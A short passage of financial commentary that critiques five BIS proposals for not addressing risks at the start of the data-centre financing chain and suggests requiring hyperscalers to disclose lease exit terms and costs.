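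None of the five proposals deals directly with the start of the chain. They would not stop hyperscalers from building too much or strengthen a contractor's balance sheet. The BIS suggests that regulators may have to do more to curb risk-taking and secrecy during booms, but it does not say how. It says the terms of data-centre leases are poorly disclosed, but the reporting it asks for covers funds' borrowing, private-credit exposures and their links with banks. A rule requiring hyperscalers to publish when they can leave a lease, and at what cost, would let bondholders check the assumption on which many data-centre loans depend.
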